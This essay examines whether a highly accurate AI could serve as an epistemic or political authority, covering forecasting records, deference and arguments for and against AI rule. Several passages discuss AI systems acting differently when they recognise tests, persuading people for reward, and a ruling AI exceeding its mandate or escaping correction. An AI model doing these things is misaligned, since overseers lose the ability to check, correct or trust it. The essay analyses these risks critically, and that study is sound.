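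Several measures could weaken both conditions. An independent body could record people's views before the authority gives its advice, then test whether those who change their minds still agree with the advice after hearing the best opposing case. Citizens' assemblies could deliberate without AI. Rival AI systems could argue for different policies, though this would help only if the systems did not all share the same moral leanings. Developers could also avoid rewarding a system when people come to agree with it, since the system could earn that reward by persuading people rather than by recommending good policy. None of these measures would show what people want free of AI influence, because even the members of an assembly that deliberates without AI will have spent years talking to AI systems beforehand.

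## How could people tell that an AI authority is almost never wrong?

People could confirm that an AI authority is almost never wrong only on the kinds of questions that come up thousands of times and have checkable answers. Few of a government's most important decisions are like that. AI systems have their best record on public questions in forecasting. In 2026 they roughly matched the best human forecasters, who are often wrong. Governments therefore have to decide how far to rely on a system whose error rate they don't know. If they all stop forming their own judgements, they will find its mistakes harder to detect.

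### What a clean record proves

Suppose an authority has answered $n$ questions without a mistake, and each answer had the same independent probability $p$ of being wrong. The chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an AI authority makes no mistakes in n trials, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 trials without a mistake, the error rate could still be as high as 3%. It takes about 3,000 such trials to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. If the authority makes one mistake, the 30,000 rises to about 47,000.

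The rule doesn't work if somebody picked the record because it was clean. If 1,000 systems are each wrong 1% of the time and each answers 100 questions, about 366 will make no mistakes. A company could show a government any one of those perfect records.

The trials also have to resemble the decisions the authority will make later. Thirty thousand correct tax assessments are weak evidence of how a system will handle a bank run. And whoever marks the answers must be more accurate than the system. If examiners wrongly mark one correct answer in 1,000 as a mistake, even a perfect system will appear to make about 30 errors in 30,000 trials.

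### Why government supplies so few trials

A parliament that passes 100 laws a year would take 300 years to pass 30,000. Those laws would also differ too much to count as repeated trials, since being right about pesticides is weak evidence of being right about pensions.

The results of a decision can also take decades to arrive, and by then the authority will be running on different software, because developers replace their models within months. A new model can be worse in some respects, as GPT-6.1 Astra was, so one model's record is only partial evidence about its successor.

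The hardest problem is that nobody sees what would have happened under a different policy. Suppose an authority orders a lockdown and 10,000 people die. The lockdown probably looks wise if 40,000 would have died without it, but it may look like a mistake if 11,000 would have. Someone has to use a model to estimate how many would have died without the lockdown, and if the authority supplies that model, it is evaluating its own decision.

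Governments can sometimes test a policy by introducing it in 50 randomly chosen towns and leaving 50 others as they are. This gives good evidence about the policy, but it is only one trial of the authority's judgement, rather than 50. Governments cannot run this kind of test on a decision to leave a currency union.

Testing a system on old decisions would provide more cases, but the outcomes may already be available to the system. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, casts doubt on several claims that AI had matched top forecasters, because those claims relied on questions whose answers were already public. The outcomes might have been in the models' training data, and a search for old news can return articles written later. Telling a model to ignore the outcomes doesn't solve this. In one study cited in the synthesis, models given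 this instruction scored very differently from models that had no information about the outcomes.

### The forecasting record

Live forecasting avoids this problem because nobody knows the answers yet. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that hundreds of entrants made forecasts on topics including the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning system, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

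The people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) that he now thinks AI is close to human performance. But he regards its recent tournament successes as more like exhibition results than wins in strict head-to-head contests.

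Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, in which ten professional forecasters (Pros) and the ten best AI forecasting systems (bots) answer the same new questions. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus combines each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median, and scores the bots against the Pros. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

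| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots improved greatly between 2025 and 2026, and Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the remaining gap between the teams is far too small to distinguish from luck. This doesn't prove that the teams are equal. In spring, Metaculus had only 99 shared questions, and the 95% range for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37. Narrowing that range to half a point either way would take about 5,200 questions if the scores remained equally variable.

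In summer, four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot, down from nine in spring. Combining bots helped only up to a point. In spring, teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, compared with −4.51 for the top bot alone, but much larger teams did worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, because most of the extra members were weaker forecasters.

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, provides similar evidence. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. But the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

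In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. Good Judgment also points out that the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. A system that copies a market could score well without being able to tell when the market is wrong.

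In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) compared the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026 with the market prices they were given. After allowing for the number of tests, Dominus found that none had clearly beaten those prices, and neither had the superforecasters' median forecast. The result therefore casts more doubt on what this part of ForecastBench can measure than on AI in particular.

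These results look much better for AI than Spiro's and Douven's, but the models in those studies had to answer from memory, while the best new systems search the news and combine several models. One system's Brier score became 3.6 times as bad when its developers removed its access to search, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. The public's median forecast has also fallen in the ForecastBench rankings, from second to 22nd by October 2025.

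But matching superforecasters is far from being almost never wrong. Their Brier score on ForecastBench was about 0.081 in 2025, which is roughly what a forecaster would get by always being 91% sure of its answers and being right 91% of the time. Some of those errors are unavoidable because the events depend partly on chance, but a government that acted on that forecaster's answers would still be wrong about one time in eleven.

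Profits are an even less reliable guide. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in its history. That may well reflect skill, but with so many traders, someone will have an extraordinary run by luck.

### What short questions leave out

Forecasting tournaments favour questions that resolve within months and have clear answers. Governments more often need to know what would happen if they adopted a policy. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

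Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a government. Central banks tend to cut interest rates when they expect a recession. An AI system might therefore correctly forecast that unemployment is more likely to rise if the bank cuts rates, even though the cut would save jobs. The bank needs a causal forecast, which compares what would happen with and without the cut in otherwise identical conditions.

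No tournament can score such a forecast directly, because only one of the two things happens. The institute is using Freeciv instead, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows as many times as they like. This is a clever way to test whether AI can reason about causes at all, but a system that correctly predicts the effects of a tax in the game could still be wrong about the effects of a tax in a real country.

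Long-range forecasts are hard to test because the results can take 50 years to arrive. Alexander mentions one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts, but it covers only human forecasters. Both people and AI systems have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026, for example, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance that year of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems. Some experts think these misses are one large mistake, since many AI abilities improve together. If so, people could not have foreseen that mistake from a long record of correct forecasts on other subjects.

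Cheap forecasts make this imbalance between short-term and long-term forecasts easier to overlook. A superforecaster team can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. An AI system could soon have a record of 30,000 live forecasts, nearly all of them about events a few weeks away. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, another forecasting company, has already worked for the British government. British officials might reasonably trust Mantic's forecast of next month's oil price but have much less reason to trust its forecast of what a new energy policy will do by 2050.

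### Testing a system that outperforms its testers

Testing gets harder as AI systems improve, partly because testers run out of difficult tasks. The research organisation METR measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In May 2026, METR said its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and the newest model on its chart had already reached that level.

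Succeeding half the time is also far from near-infallibility. To show that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks that take a person a month, testers would need about 3,000 such tasks. If people had to complete each one to provide a reference answer, that would take 250 years of work.

A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. An AI system might learn to do something similar, without anyone intending it, if its developers reward good behaviour mainly in situations that look like tests. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked during a test that someone seemed to be testing it. Auditors can make tests harder to recognise by hiding cases with known answers among a system's ordinary work.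 This helps with routine decisions such as benefit claims, but it would be hard to simulate a war convincingly enough to test decisions about one.

Finally, the people marking the answers may know less than the system. Suppose a judge is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions and an AI system is right about 99%, with independent errors. They will disagree on 10.8% of questions, and the judge will be wrong in about 92% of those disagreements. If a new version of the system is right 99.9% of the time, it makes a tenth as many errors, but the judge sees disagreement fall only to 10.1%.

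Some answers are much easier to check than to find. A weak chess player can see that a grandmaster has been checkmated, and a computer can verify each step of a formal proof. A recommendation to raise the retirement age has no such test. Other AI systems could help judge it, but they tend to accept wrong answers that match their own.

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) treat falsifiability as a condition of trust. For a government, this could mean refusing advice unless the adviser states what would count against it. An AI that recommended raising the retirement age, for example, would have to predict how many 66-year-olds would be working three years later. A wrong prediction would be stronger evidence of a mistake than a correct one would be of success, because the policy might still be unfair or have worse effects later.

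In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) doubt that testing a model's answers is enough. They argue that language models continue text in plausible ways without forming beliefs about the world, and that fluent answers give people "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". The forecasting results are some evidence against the stronger part of this view, because a forecast of the price of oil is scored against the actual price, and plausible wording doesn't improve the score. But most policy advice is never scored this way, so an official may have little besides its fluency to judge it by.

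### The case for replacing your own judgement

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea of preemption, in which an authority's verdict on what to do replaces your own reasons. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended it to authorities on what to believe. On Raz's account, you have reason to follow an authority if you will do better that way than by following your own judgement. The usual evidence for this is that the authority has a better track record than you do.

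The argument for deferring to a more accurate AI system is strongest when a person disagrees with it. Suppose an AI system is right about 95% of yes-or-no questions and a minister about 70%, with independent errors. They will disagree on 32% of questions, and the AI system will be right in 89% of those cases. If the minister always follows it, she will be right 95% of the time. Her accuracy will fall if she follows her own view in any share of the disagreements, chosen more or less at random. If she does so in a quarter of them, she will be right about 89% of the time.

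The minister could also count her reasons twice by weighing them again. If she doubts a new railway because of its cost, and the AI system has already taken that cost into account, she shouldn't treat it as a further reason to doubt the system's recommendation.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems could be epistemic authorities but argues against letting them replace people's own reasons. He first objects that an authority can miss something a non-expert knows. For example, a local engineer may have seen a new, unrecorded crack in a bridge. Lange worries that AI's success will lead people to assume it has already considered everything, which he calls "AI infallibility bias". The engineer might then not report the crack because she assumes the system knows about it.

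Lange also argues that deference can leave people stuck with a bad source of information. Someone who suspects a human expert can look for hesitation or inconsistency, but he thinks AI systems lack these signs and may also choose what their users read. He overstates the difference. Today's models can express doubt and set out their reasoning, and people can catch them in contradictions. But they can also express unwarranted confidence, and a user who gets all her news from one system will have trouble spotting what it leaves out.

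His other objection is that someone who gives up her own reasons may get nothing to replace them. If a doctor accepts a diagnosis without knowing the reasons for it, she can't explain it to the patient or notice when new symptoms contradict it. An AI system that gave good explanations would largely meet this objection, if those explanations were the real basis for its verdict.

### One reason among others

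Lange proposes that people treat an AI system's output as one reason among others, though often a very strong one. They should defer by default to a system that has proved itself, and withhold or reconsider that deference in four situations:

- **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system.
- **Signs of unreliability:** there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same error.
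- **Conflicting authority:** a human or AI source of similar reliability disagrees.
- **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

The engineer who saw the crack would have novel evidence. She could give it to the system and ask again, or weigh it against the system's conclusion herself. Lange thinks few current AI systems meet his requirements for authority, though some medical imaging systems come close.

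His view is closer to preemption than he suggests. When none of the four conditions applies, the user defers, and her own opinion makes no difference to what she believes. A defender of preemption could also accept most of the conditions, since an authority's record gives no reason to follow it outside the area where it earned that record. The two views then differ mainly on whether people should keep their own reasons in mind while they defer.

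### When the user's judgement only adds noise

Suppose the minister has no special evidence, and her opinion is just a less accurate answer to the same question. She loses no accuracy by weighing her opinion against the AI system's, provided she does it correctly. The system's 95% accuracy corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, and her 70% corresponds to odds of 7 to 3. When they disagree, the combined odds favour the system by about 8 to 1, so she should follow it every time. She can still use her opinion to judge how confident to be, because the system is right about 98% of the time when she agrees with it and 89% when she doesn't. If she were right only half the time, her opinion would deserve no weight, and weighing would give the same result as preemption.

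Real people are unlikely to get the weights right. Suppose an AI system's estimates of a railway's cost are typically off by £1 billion and the minister's by £5 billion, with independent errors and no overall tendency to guess high or low. With the best possible weights, her estimate would make up about 4% of the combined estimate and reduce the typical error by only about 2%. If she gave the two estimates equal weight, the typical error would rise from £1 billion to about £2.5 billion.

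The same danger applies to Lange's conditions, because users can think they have novel evidence when they don't. Suppose an official reviews 10,000 decisions by an AI authority. She corrects half of its mistakes but wrongly overrides 1% of its correct decisions.

| AI's error rate | Mistakes without her | Mistakes she corrects | Correct decisions she spoils | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
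| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 500 | 90 | 590 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 50 | 99 | 149 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 5 | about 100 | about 105 |

The official improves the results only if the AI system is wrong more than about 2% of the time. When it is wrong only 1 time in 1,000, about 100 of her 105 interventions are mistakes, and she leaves about ten times as many errors as there would be without her. Lange's view therefore doesn't support letting people overrule a reliable system whenever they think they have spotted an error.

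The user should usually set aside her opinion about the answer, but not facts the system lacks, such as a crack in a bridge. She can also use the conditions to ask for a second look instead of imposing her own answer. This does little harm when the decision can wait, but it helps only if the second look can establish who is right.

The table also counts all mistakes equally. If the five mistakes she corrects include an unnecessary war, and the 100 decisions she spoils concern parking permits, she clearly does more good than harm. And a government has to know the AI system's error rate to tell which row of the table applies. By the rule of three, it would take about 150 trials without an error to show that the rate was below 2%. A government could easily run that many trials on parking permits, but it will never have 150 comparable decisions about going to war.

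### When everyone defers

Lange's account depends on people being able to recognise when one of the conditions applies. He worries that doctors, lawyers and engineers who constantly defer to AI will lose that ability, and argues that his view protects against this because it keeps them involved. He offers no measurements, and his default rule makes the protection doubtful. If the conditions apply in one case in 1,000, an engineer who follows the rule will defer in the other 999. To keep that ability, she would need to practise making her own assessments even when they didn't affect the result.

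Marchal and colleagues warn of the same loss of skill and suggest "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human abilities. They also worry that human review of AI systems' work could become obsolete. Students who learn medicine from an AI system may never acquire an independent way to judge its diagnoses, so they might agree with a diagnosis because it is right or only because the system taught them.

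Some of the human forecasts that AI could be checked against are already no longer independent of it. Top human forecasters now use AI for research, and in one experiment with 991 people, an AI assistant improved participants' accuracy by 24% to 28%. When people forecast with AI's help, their agreement with an AI system is weaker evidence that the system is right. Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets soon. Testers who compared an AI system with market prices would then be comparing it mostly with other AI systems, and they wouldn't discover a mistake the systems shared until the outcome was known.

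Each person can have a good reason to defer to an AI authority even though everyone would be better off if some people didn't. Suppose 100 towns ask the same AI authority how to design their storm drains, and its designs are usually better than those of local engineers. Any single town does best to follow it. But if all 100 do, and the designs share a flaw, every town may flood in the same storm, and people may blame the heavy rain instead of the designs. If ten towns had kept their own engineers, most of them would have had slightly worse drains in ordinary years, but their streets might have stayed dry in the storm, and the other 90 might have learned from them what was wrong with the AI's designs.

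## Would being almost always right give AI systems the right to rule?

Being almost always right would give an AI collective a strong claim to be heard, but probably not a right to rule. Some objections to rule by experts are about greed, prejudice and other human failings, which a good enough AI system might not have. Others apply however accurate the ruler is, because they are about whether people could recognise, understand or remove such a ruler. The hardest question for critics of AI rule is what they owe people who suffer because a less capable government decided badly.

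To consider the strongest case for AI rule, suppose the collective is right 99.9% of the time on every public question, including questions of value.

### Who made you boss?

David Estlund, the philosopher who introduced the word "epistocracy", divides the case for epistocracy into three claims: some political questions have correct answers, some people know more of them than others, and their knowledge justifies giving them power over everyone else. He accepts the first two and rejects the third, which he calls the "expert/boss fallacy". The philosopher Jason Brennan illustrates the fallacy with his sister-in-law, a dietitian, who knows better than he does what he should eat but isn't entitled to force a diet on him. The example appears in *Return of the Philosopher King?*, an extract from his book *Against Democracy* published by Bleeding Heart Libertarians.

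The AI collective would be in the same position as the dietitian. Its defenders need a further principle to show that accuracy gives it the right to rule. They might say that experts deserve obedience, but Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, asks why respecting experts should mean obeying them, when people could show respect by listening carefully or giving them trophies.

Brennan agrees that knowledge alone doesn't entitle anyone to rule, but he uses this point to argue against democracy, because voters also have power over other people. He proposes an "anti-authority tenet": if some citizens are ignorant, incompetent or morally unreasonable about politics, that justifies reducing or removing their power in order to protect innocent people. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, he argues that epistocracy is less intrinsically unjust than democracy with universal suffrage, though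 not perfectly just.

Brennan's argument offers a reason to take power away from some people, but it doesn't show who should have it instead. If voters keep electing governments that wreck the banking system, that may be a reason, on his view, to take bank regulation away from them. But that responsibility could go to a committee, a random group of citizens who have studied the subject, or an AI system. Brennan says his argument leaves open what, if anything, justifies political power.

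Brennan also opposes rule by a philosopher king. He thinks governing is too difficult for one person, and that such a powerful office would attract people who would abuse it. He prefers systems such as extra votes for better-informed citizens, or an expert body that can veto laws but not make them. An AI collective might be able to govern, and it would not have sought the office. But people who want to abuse that power could try to take control of the collective instead.

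### When does a gap in competence matter?

Estlund thinks democrats have to take the challenge from superior rulers seriously. In *Epistocratic Paternalism* (2019), he points out that democracy still subjects people to others' power, since someone who votes against a law has to obey it. He suggests that democracy is special because this subjection is symmetrical, meaning that any two people have the same legal power over each other. If people have a right against asymmetrical subjection, epistocracy violates it.

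He compares this with the right against paternalism, which allows adults to make their own mistakes. Children don't have that right to the same extent, because they can make serious mistakes that their parents would avoid. But a gap in competence is probably not enough to justify paternalism unless the person also falls below some threshold of competence. For example, a brilliant investor may not take over a competent adult's savings just because she would earn a higher return.

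So even if an AI collective is right 99.9% of the time and an electorate 80%, anyone arguing for AI rule must also show that 80% is too low. The threshold may be higher in politics than in private life, since political decisions affect other people. For the same reason, a competent adult who is free to eat badly can still lose his licence for driving badly. Estlund claims only that democrats need an answer to the case for epistocracy, not that the case is unanswerable.

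AI complicates his objection, because he defines symmetrical subjection in terms of one person's power over another. If an AI collective ruled everyone equally and no person controlled it, no person would gain power over anyone else. In practice, though, the people who wrote its instructions, ran its computers and decided when to replace it would have a power that nobody else had.

### Could people recognise the right expert?

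Viehoff reaches Estlund's conclusion without denying that political expertise exists or requiring that every reasonable person accept a government's justification. He defines authority as the power to give people a duty by telling them to do something. Adapting Raz's account, he argues that an expert can have this power only if obeying her helps people do what they already ought to do. When a passenger collapses on a plane and a doctor tells you how to revive him, you should follow her orders, because that is the best way to carry out your existing duty to help.

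Obedience is useful here because it compensates for your own unreliability, but it can do so only if you are better at identifying the expert than at working out the right action yourself. Suppose a citizen is right about hard moral questions 70% of the time, one AI system is right 99.9% of the time, and a rival system is right only 40% of the time. If she picks a system by tossing a coin and obeys it, she will be right about 70% of the time, the same as if she had decided for herself. If she is more likely to pick the rival because it shares her prejudices, she will do worse.

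Political authority also requires most people to obey the same expert, because a country can't run two systems of property law at once. People can often agree about an expert's record without having her skills, just as someone who can't make shoes can still tell whether they fit. But Viehoff argues that people can judge an expert's moral record only by their own considered moral views. If supporters and opponents of assisted dying each look for the system with the best moral judgement, they will probably choose different ones, even if one is nearly infallible.

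A record of accurate forecasts would not solve this problem, because governments do more than advise people on how to achieve their goals. For example, they require parents to send their children to school whatever the parents think, so they have to judge which considerations matter most.

People could instead obey without knowing what makes the ruler reliable, as young children obey their parents. For example, everyone might follow whichever AI system the constitution named. That would produce agreement, but Viehoff thinks such policies are very probably not worth adopting. One danger is that people who don't know why they are obeying a system can't tell when the reason no longer holds, for instance after a faulty software update.

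The argument depends on deep moral disagreement continuing, which Viehoff treats as a widely accepted conjecture about societies like ours. Kogelmann (2022), in *Finding the Epistocrats*, makes a parallel argument about human voters: no one can identify the politically competent, so a government couldn't know whose votes to give more weight.

Viehoff's argument is about whether people have a duty to obey, which is a separate question from whether a state may force them to. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, consider both questions in the debate about who should choose AI systems' values. They think illegitimate coercion is a more promising objection to leaving the choice to experts than illegitimate authority. But they say this objection depends on showing that an AI system's values can coerce its users, that this would be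 illegitimate, that a democratic choice of values would justify the coercion, and that a choice by experts could not prevent the wrong. An AI government would coerce people through its police and courts, but its critics would still have to show that a vote could justify this coercion when superior judgement could not.

### Dahl's case against guardians

The American political scientist Robert Dahl called rule by a specially qualified elite "guardianship" and discussed it in two chapters of *Democracy and its critics* (Dahl, 1989). He had already written about it in connection with nuclear weapons, a subject so technical that leaving it to experts might seem sensible. Dahl said guardians would need to know what the public good is, know how to achieve it, and have the virtue to pursue it. He thought these demands were practically impossible to meet, and that no identifiable group had shown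 it could meet them.

Dahl argues partly that people are too ignorant or selfish to be guardians. AI might not share these limits. No official can master epidemiology, tax law and missile defence, but an AI collective might know all three better than the specialists do. It would also have no relatives to enrich or pension to protect. A good enough collective would therefore defeat this part of his case.

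Moral knowledge is harder. More intelligence doesn't remove the difficulty if there are no moral facts, or if people can't tell who knows them. A lack of greed doesn't make an AI system virtuous either, because training can give it goals that nobody intended.

Shaveko (2024), in *The democracy and substantive justice*, discusses Dahl's further arguments that an elite might know the moral truth but not act on it unless the people control it, and that only the people can decide who belongs to the elite. Both arguments apply to AI with little change. Somebody would have to certify the collective as the guardian, and if it certified itself, nobody else could check the decision. Shaveko rejects Dahl's arguments and doubts that universal suffrage is morally justified, because some people inevitably have more of the virtues and skills that governing requires. This inequality is a reason to want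 better rulers, but a divided society would still need a way to pick them.

### What a people would lose

Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, counts AI rule as epistocracy only if the system is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, individually or collectively. A system that outperformed every minister would not meet this standard if a well-run citizens' assembly could do better.

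In his abstract, Donahue claims that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to AI rule. He doesn't list them there, but some familiar ones depend on the rulers being human. If a government gave graduates extra votes, most of those votes would go to people from richer families, who might use them to help people like themselves. An AI system has no family or class, though its training could still bias it. Extra votes for graduates could also insult everyone else, whereas few people feel insulted that a calculator is better than they are at arithmetic.

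Donahue argues that epistocracy is nevertheless "fundamentally flawed" because none of its forms gives a people enough opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. He calls this the Collective Moral Achievement Objection and presents it as a new reason to value democracy. The objection concerns a people as a whole; individuals could still be brave or generous under AI rule. It doesn't depend on the AI making mistakes, so a more accurate system would not answer it.

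The campaign against the British slave trade shows what he might have in mind. It began in 1787, and after petitions, boycotts and debates, Parliament banned the trade in 1807. If an AI ruler had ordered the ban, the British would have had less reason to see it as their own achievement. But an order in 1787 would have spared hundreds of thousands of Africans from British slave ships. It is hard to justify leaving them to that fate so that the British could end the trade themselves.

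Donahue's objection is more convincing when delay does little harm, or mainly harms the people who are deciding. It would be weaker if a people could achieve enough in other ways, for example by founding charities or building a just AI government. But later generations would only inherit that government, and they might have few chances to achieve anything comparable together.

Lechterman uses the algocrat, his imagined AI ruler, to test another common defence of democracy, that equal political power expresses people's equality. A king's power implies that he is worth more than his subjects. The algocrat would not live among the people it ruled or expect social privileges, so Lechterman thinks this defence may fail against it. But the defence may still work, because the people who maintained the algocrat could become a privileged class.

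Lechterman finds more promise in the idea that people should be able to see their society as their own creation. Under an algocrat, even good laws would come from somewhere else, and citizens might feel alienated from them. He doesn't know how much weight this concern deserves, and says many people might accept some alienation in return for much less injustice.

An AI ruler could try to reduce alienation by following what citizens want, as shown by their purchases, searches and travel. Lechterman discusses such a proposal, which the writer Jamie Susskind calls "data democracy". But online behaviour often reveals people's impulses more than their values. Someone who reads bad news until 2 a.m. may not want the government to give him more of it. Such a system would also skip public debate, in which people test their preferences and sometimes change them.

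*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that AI rule would damage self-respect. People normally support leaders conditionally and can withdraw that support, but nobody would seem qualified to resist a judgement that everyone called superintelligent. Citizens would then stop seeing themselves as people whose claims count. This prediction may be too gloomy, since most participants in the Global Dialogues survey rejected AI rule even if the AI were more accurate.

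### Rulers whom nobody can follow

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. To test what happens when that assumption fails, Rost, who runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, imagines a superintelligent system with a limited job, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Elected governments keep all their other powers, can override or dissolve the system, and must renew its mandate regularly. He also assumes that the system is at least trying to do its job.

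Rost evaluates this arrangement on six dimensions and treats failure on any one of them as enough to make it inadequate.

| Dimension | Question | Rost's result |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does it have a defensible right to make binding decisions? | Fails, and better design cannot repair it |
| Accountability | Can people see what it does, demand reasons and impose penalties? | Depends on technical progress |
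| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can the people it governs contest and control it? | Fails, and better design cannot repair it |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Can government continue if it breaks down? | Fails, but better design might help |

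The failure on legitimacy concerns public reason, an idea from the American philosopher John Rawls. Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if all reasonable citizens can endorse the essentials of the constitution behind it, so governments must justify their use of power in terms those citizens can understand and assess. A ban on Sunday trading would fail this test if the only reason for it was a religious text that many citizens reject, but might pass if it was meant to give shop workers a day off.

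Rost distinguishes opaque AI systems, whose reasoning is hidden, from incomprehensible ones, whose reasoning people could see in full and still not follow. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether offenders will commit more crimes, but required warnings about its limitations. COMPAS was opaque because its developer kept its method secret. Disclosure or better research tools could in principle remove this kind of opacity. Rost thinks we should expect a superintelligent system to be incomprehensible, because a system limited to reasoning that people can follow would lose much of its advantage.

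That underestimates the difference between finding an answer and justifying it. A minister can't show the public how her brain reached a decision, and nobody asks her to. Similarly, an AI system might find a good pension reform by an incomprehensible process and then defend it with arguments that any citizen could check. This would not always work, because a flood plan that balanced thousands of interacting estimates might have no short justification. Rost accepts that if opacity is the only problem, the problem becomes a technical one.

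The philosopher Thomas Mulligan objects that arguments from public reason against epistocracy would also rule out democracy and every other plausible system. If he is right, these arguments can't show that AI rule is worse than the alternatives. There is also a practical problem, whatever philosophers conclude. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that even correct decisions look arbitrary when they come without a justification people can understand, which weakens public belief that the government has a right to make them.

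The other failure that Rost says design can't repair concerns non-domination, the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit's view of freedom. On this view, you are unfree if someone has an unchecked power to interfere in your life, even if they never use it. A tenant whose landlord could evict him at any moment depends on the landlord's goodwill, however kind the landlord is. People ruled by an AI that was right 99.9% of the time would be in the same position as this tenant.

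The usual remedy for domination is to give people more control over whoever has the power. For example, legislators can change a central bank's mandate, and economists can tell them whether it is meeting its targets. Rost argues that with a superintelligent system, domination comes from the gap in ability, which new rules don't close. People might keep a legal right to overrule the system but be unable to tell when they should, or to make it comply.

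If overseers can't evaluate an AI ruler's work, they can't judge its explanations, challenge its decisions or know when to impose a penalty, so these safeguards tend to fail together. By contrast, if a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor and eventually replace her.

Legal limits on the system's role would also come under pressure. Parliaments impressed by its success might vote to give it more work, it might exceed its mandate in a crisis and receive approval afterwards, or it might find that every problem is connected to the one it is responsible for. Ancient Rome limited its emergency dictators to six months, and in 458 BC Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days. But he had to go on living among people who expected him to resign, and an AI system might have no such reason to give up its powers.

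Rost considers a single AI system and suggests that several could check one another. Such checks might help if one system failed, although shared errors would limit the benefit. They would do less for non-domination. A citizen who can't contest a superintelligent system's decisions doesn't gain control over it just because another superintelligent system can contest them. She might gain some control if one of the systems worked for her, but she would then have to trust that system.

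A sceptic could object that Rost's conclusion is built into his test, because his standards come from democratic theory. Rost replies that real institutions get mixed results on the same dimensions: central banks do fairly well on accountability, while the European Union does less well on non-domination. These examples show that the test can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any superintelligent ruler could pass it, so someone who cares only about results can still reject the standards themselves.

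### What about the victims of bad decisions?

Suppose an elected government's flood policy would lead to 500 deaths over ten years, and the AI collective's policy would lead to 50. A defender of AI rule can say that the 450 people the collective would save shouldn't have to die so that their neighbours can enjoy public reason, non-domination or moral achievement. Some of them voted against the government, and others are children who can't vote. Brennan compares an electorate with a jury. A defendant can object to jurors who ignored the evidence, and Brennan thinks citizens have a similar complaint against incompetent voters.

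This is the strongest argument for AI rule because it is based on the harm that one group of people does to another through bad government, not on the idea that experts deserve power as a reward. Each critic can reply, but some replies are stronger than others.

Estlund already gives the victims some weight, because he allows that a large enough failure of competence could override the right against asymmetrical subjection. He could say that 450 deaths justify taking flood policy away from voters, but not other policies. He would struggle to say how many deaths are enough.

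Viehoff can accept that these deaths are a reason to use expertise when designing institutions and choosing representatives. But citizens who can't tell which system would save those lives don't benefit from a duty to obey the best system. His reply is weaker for floods than for most subjects, because people with very different values can all count the dead. It is stronger for assisted dying, because people disagree about which deaths are harms.

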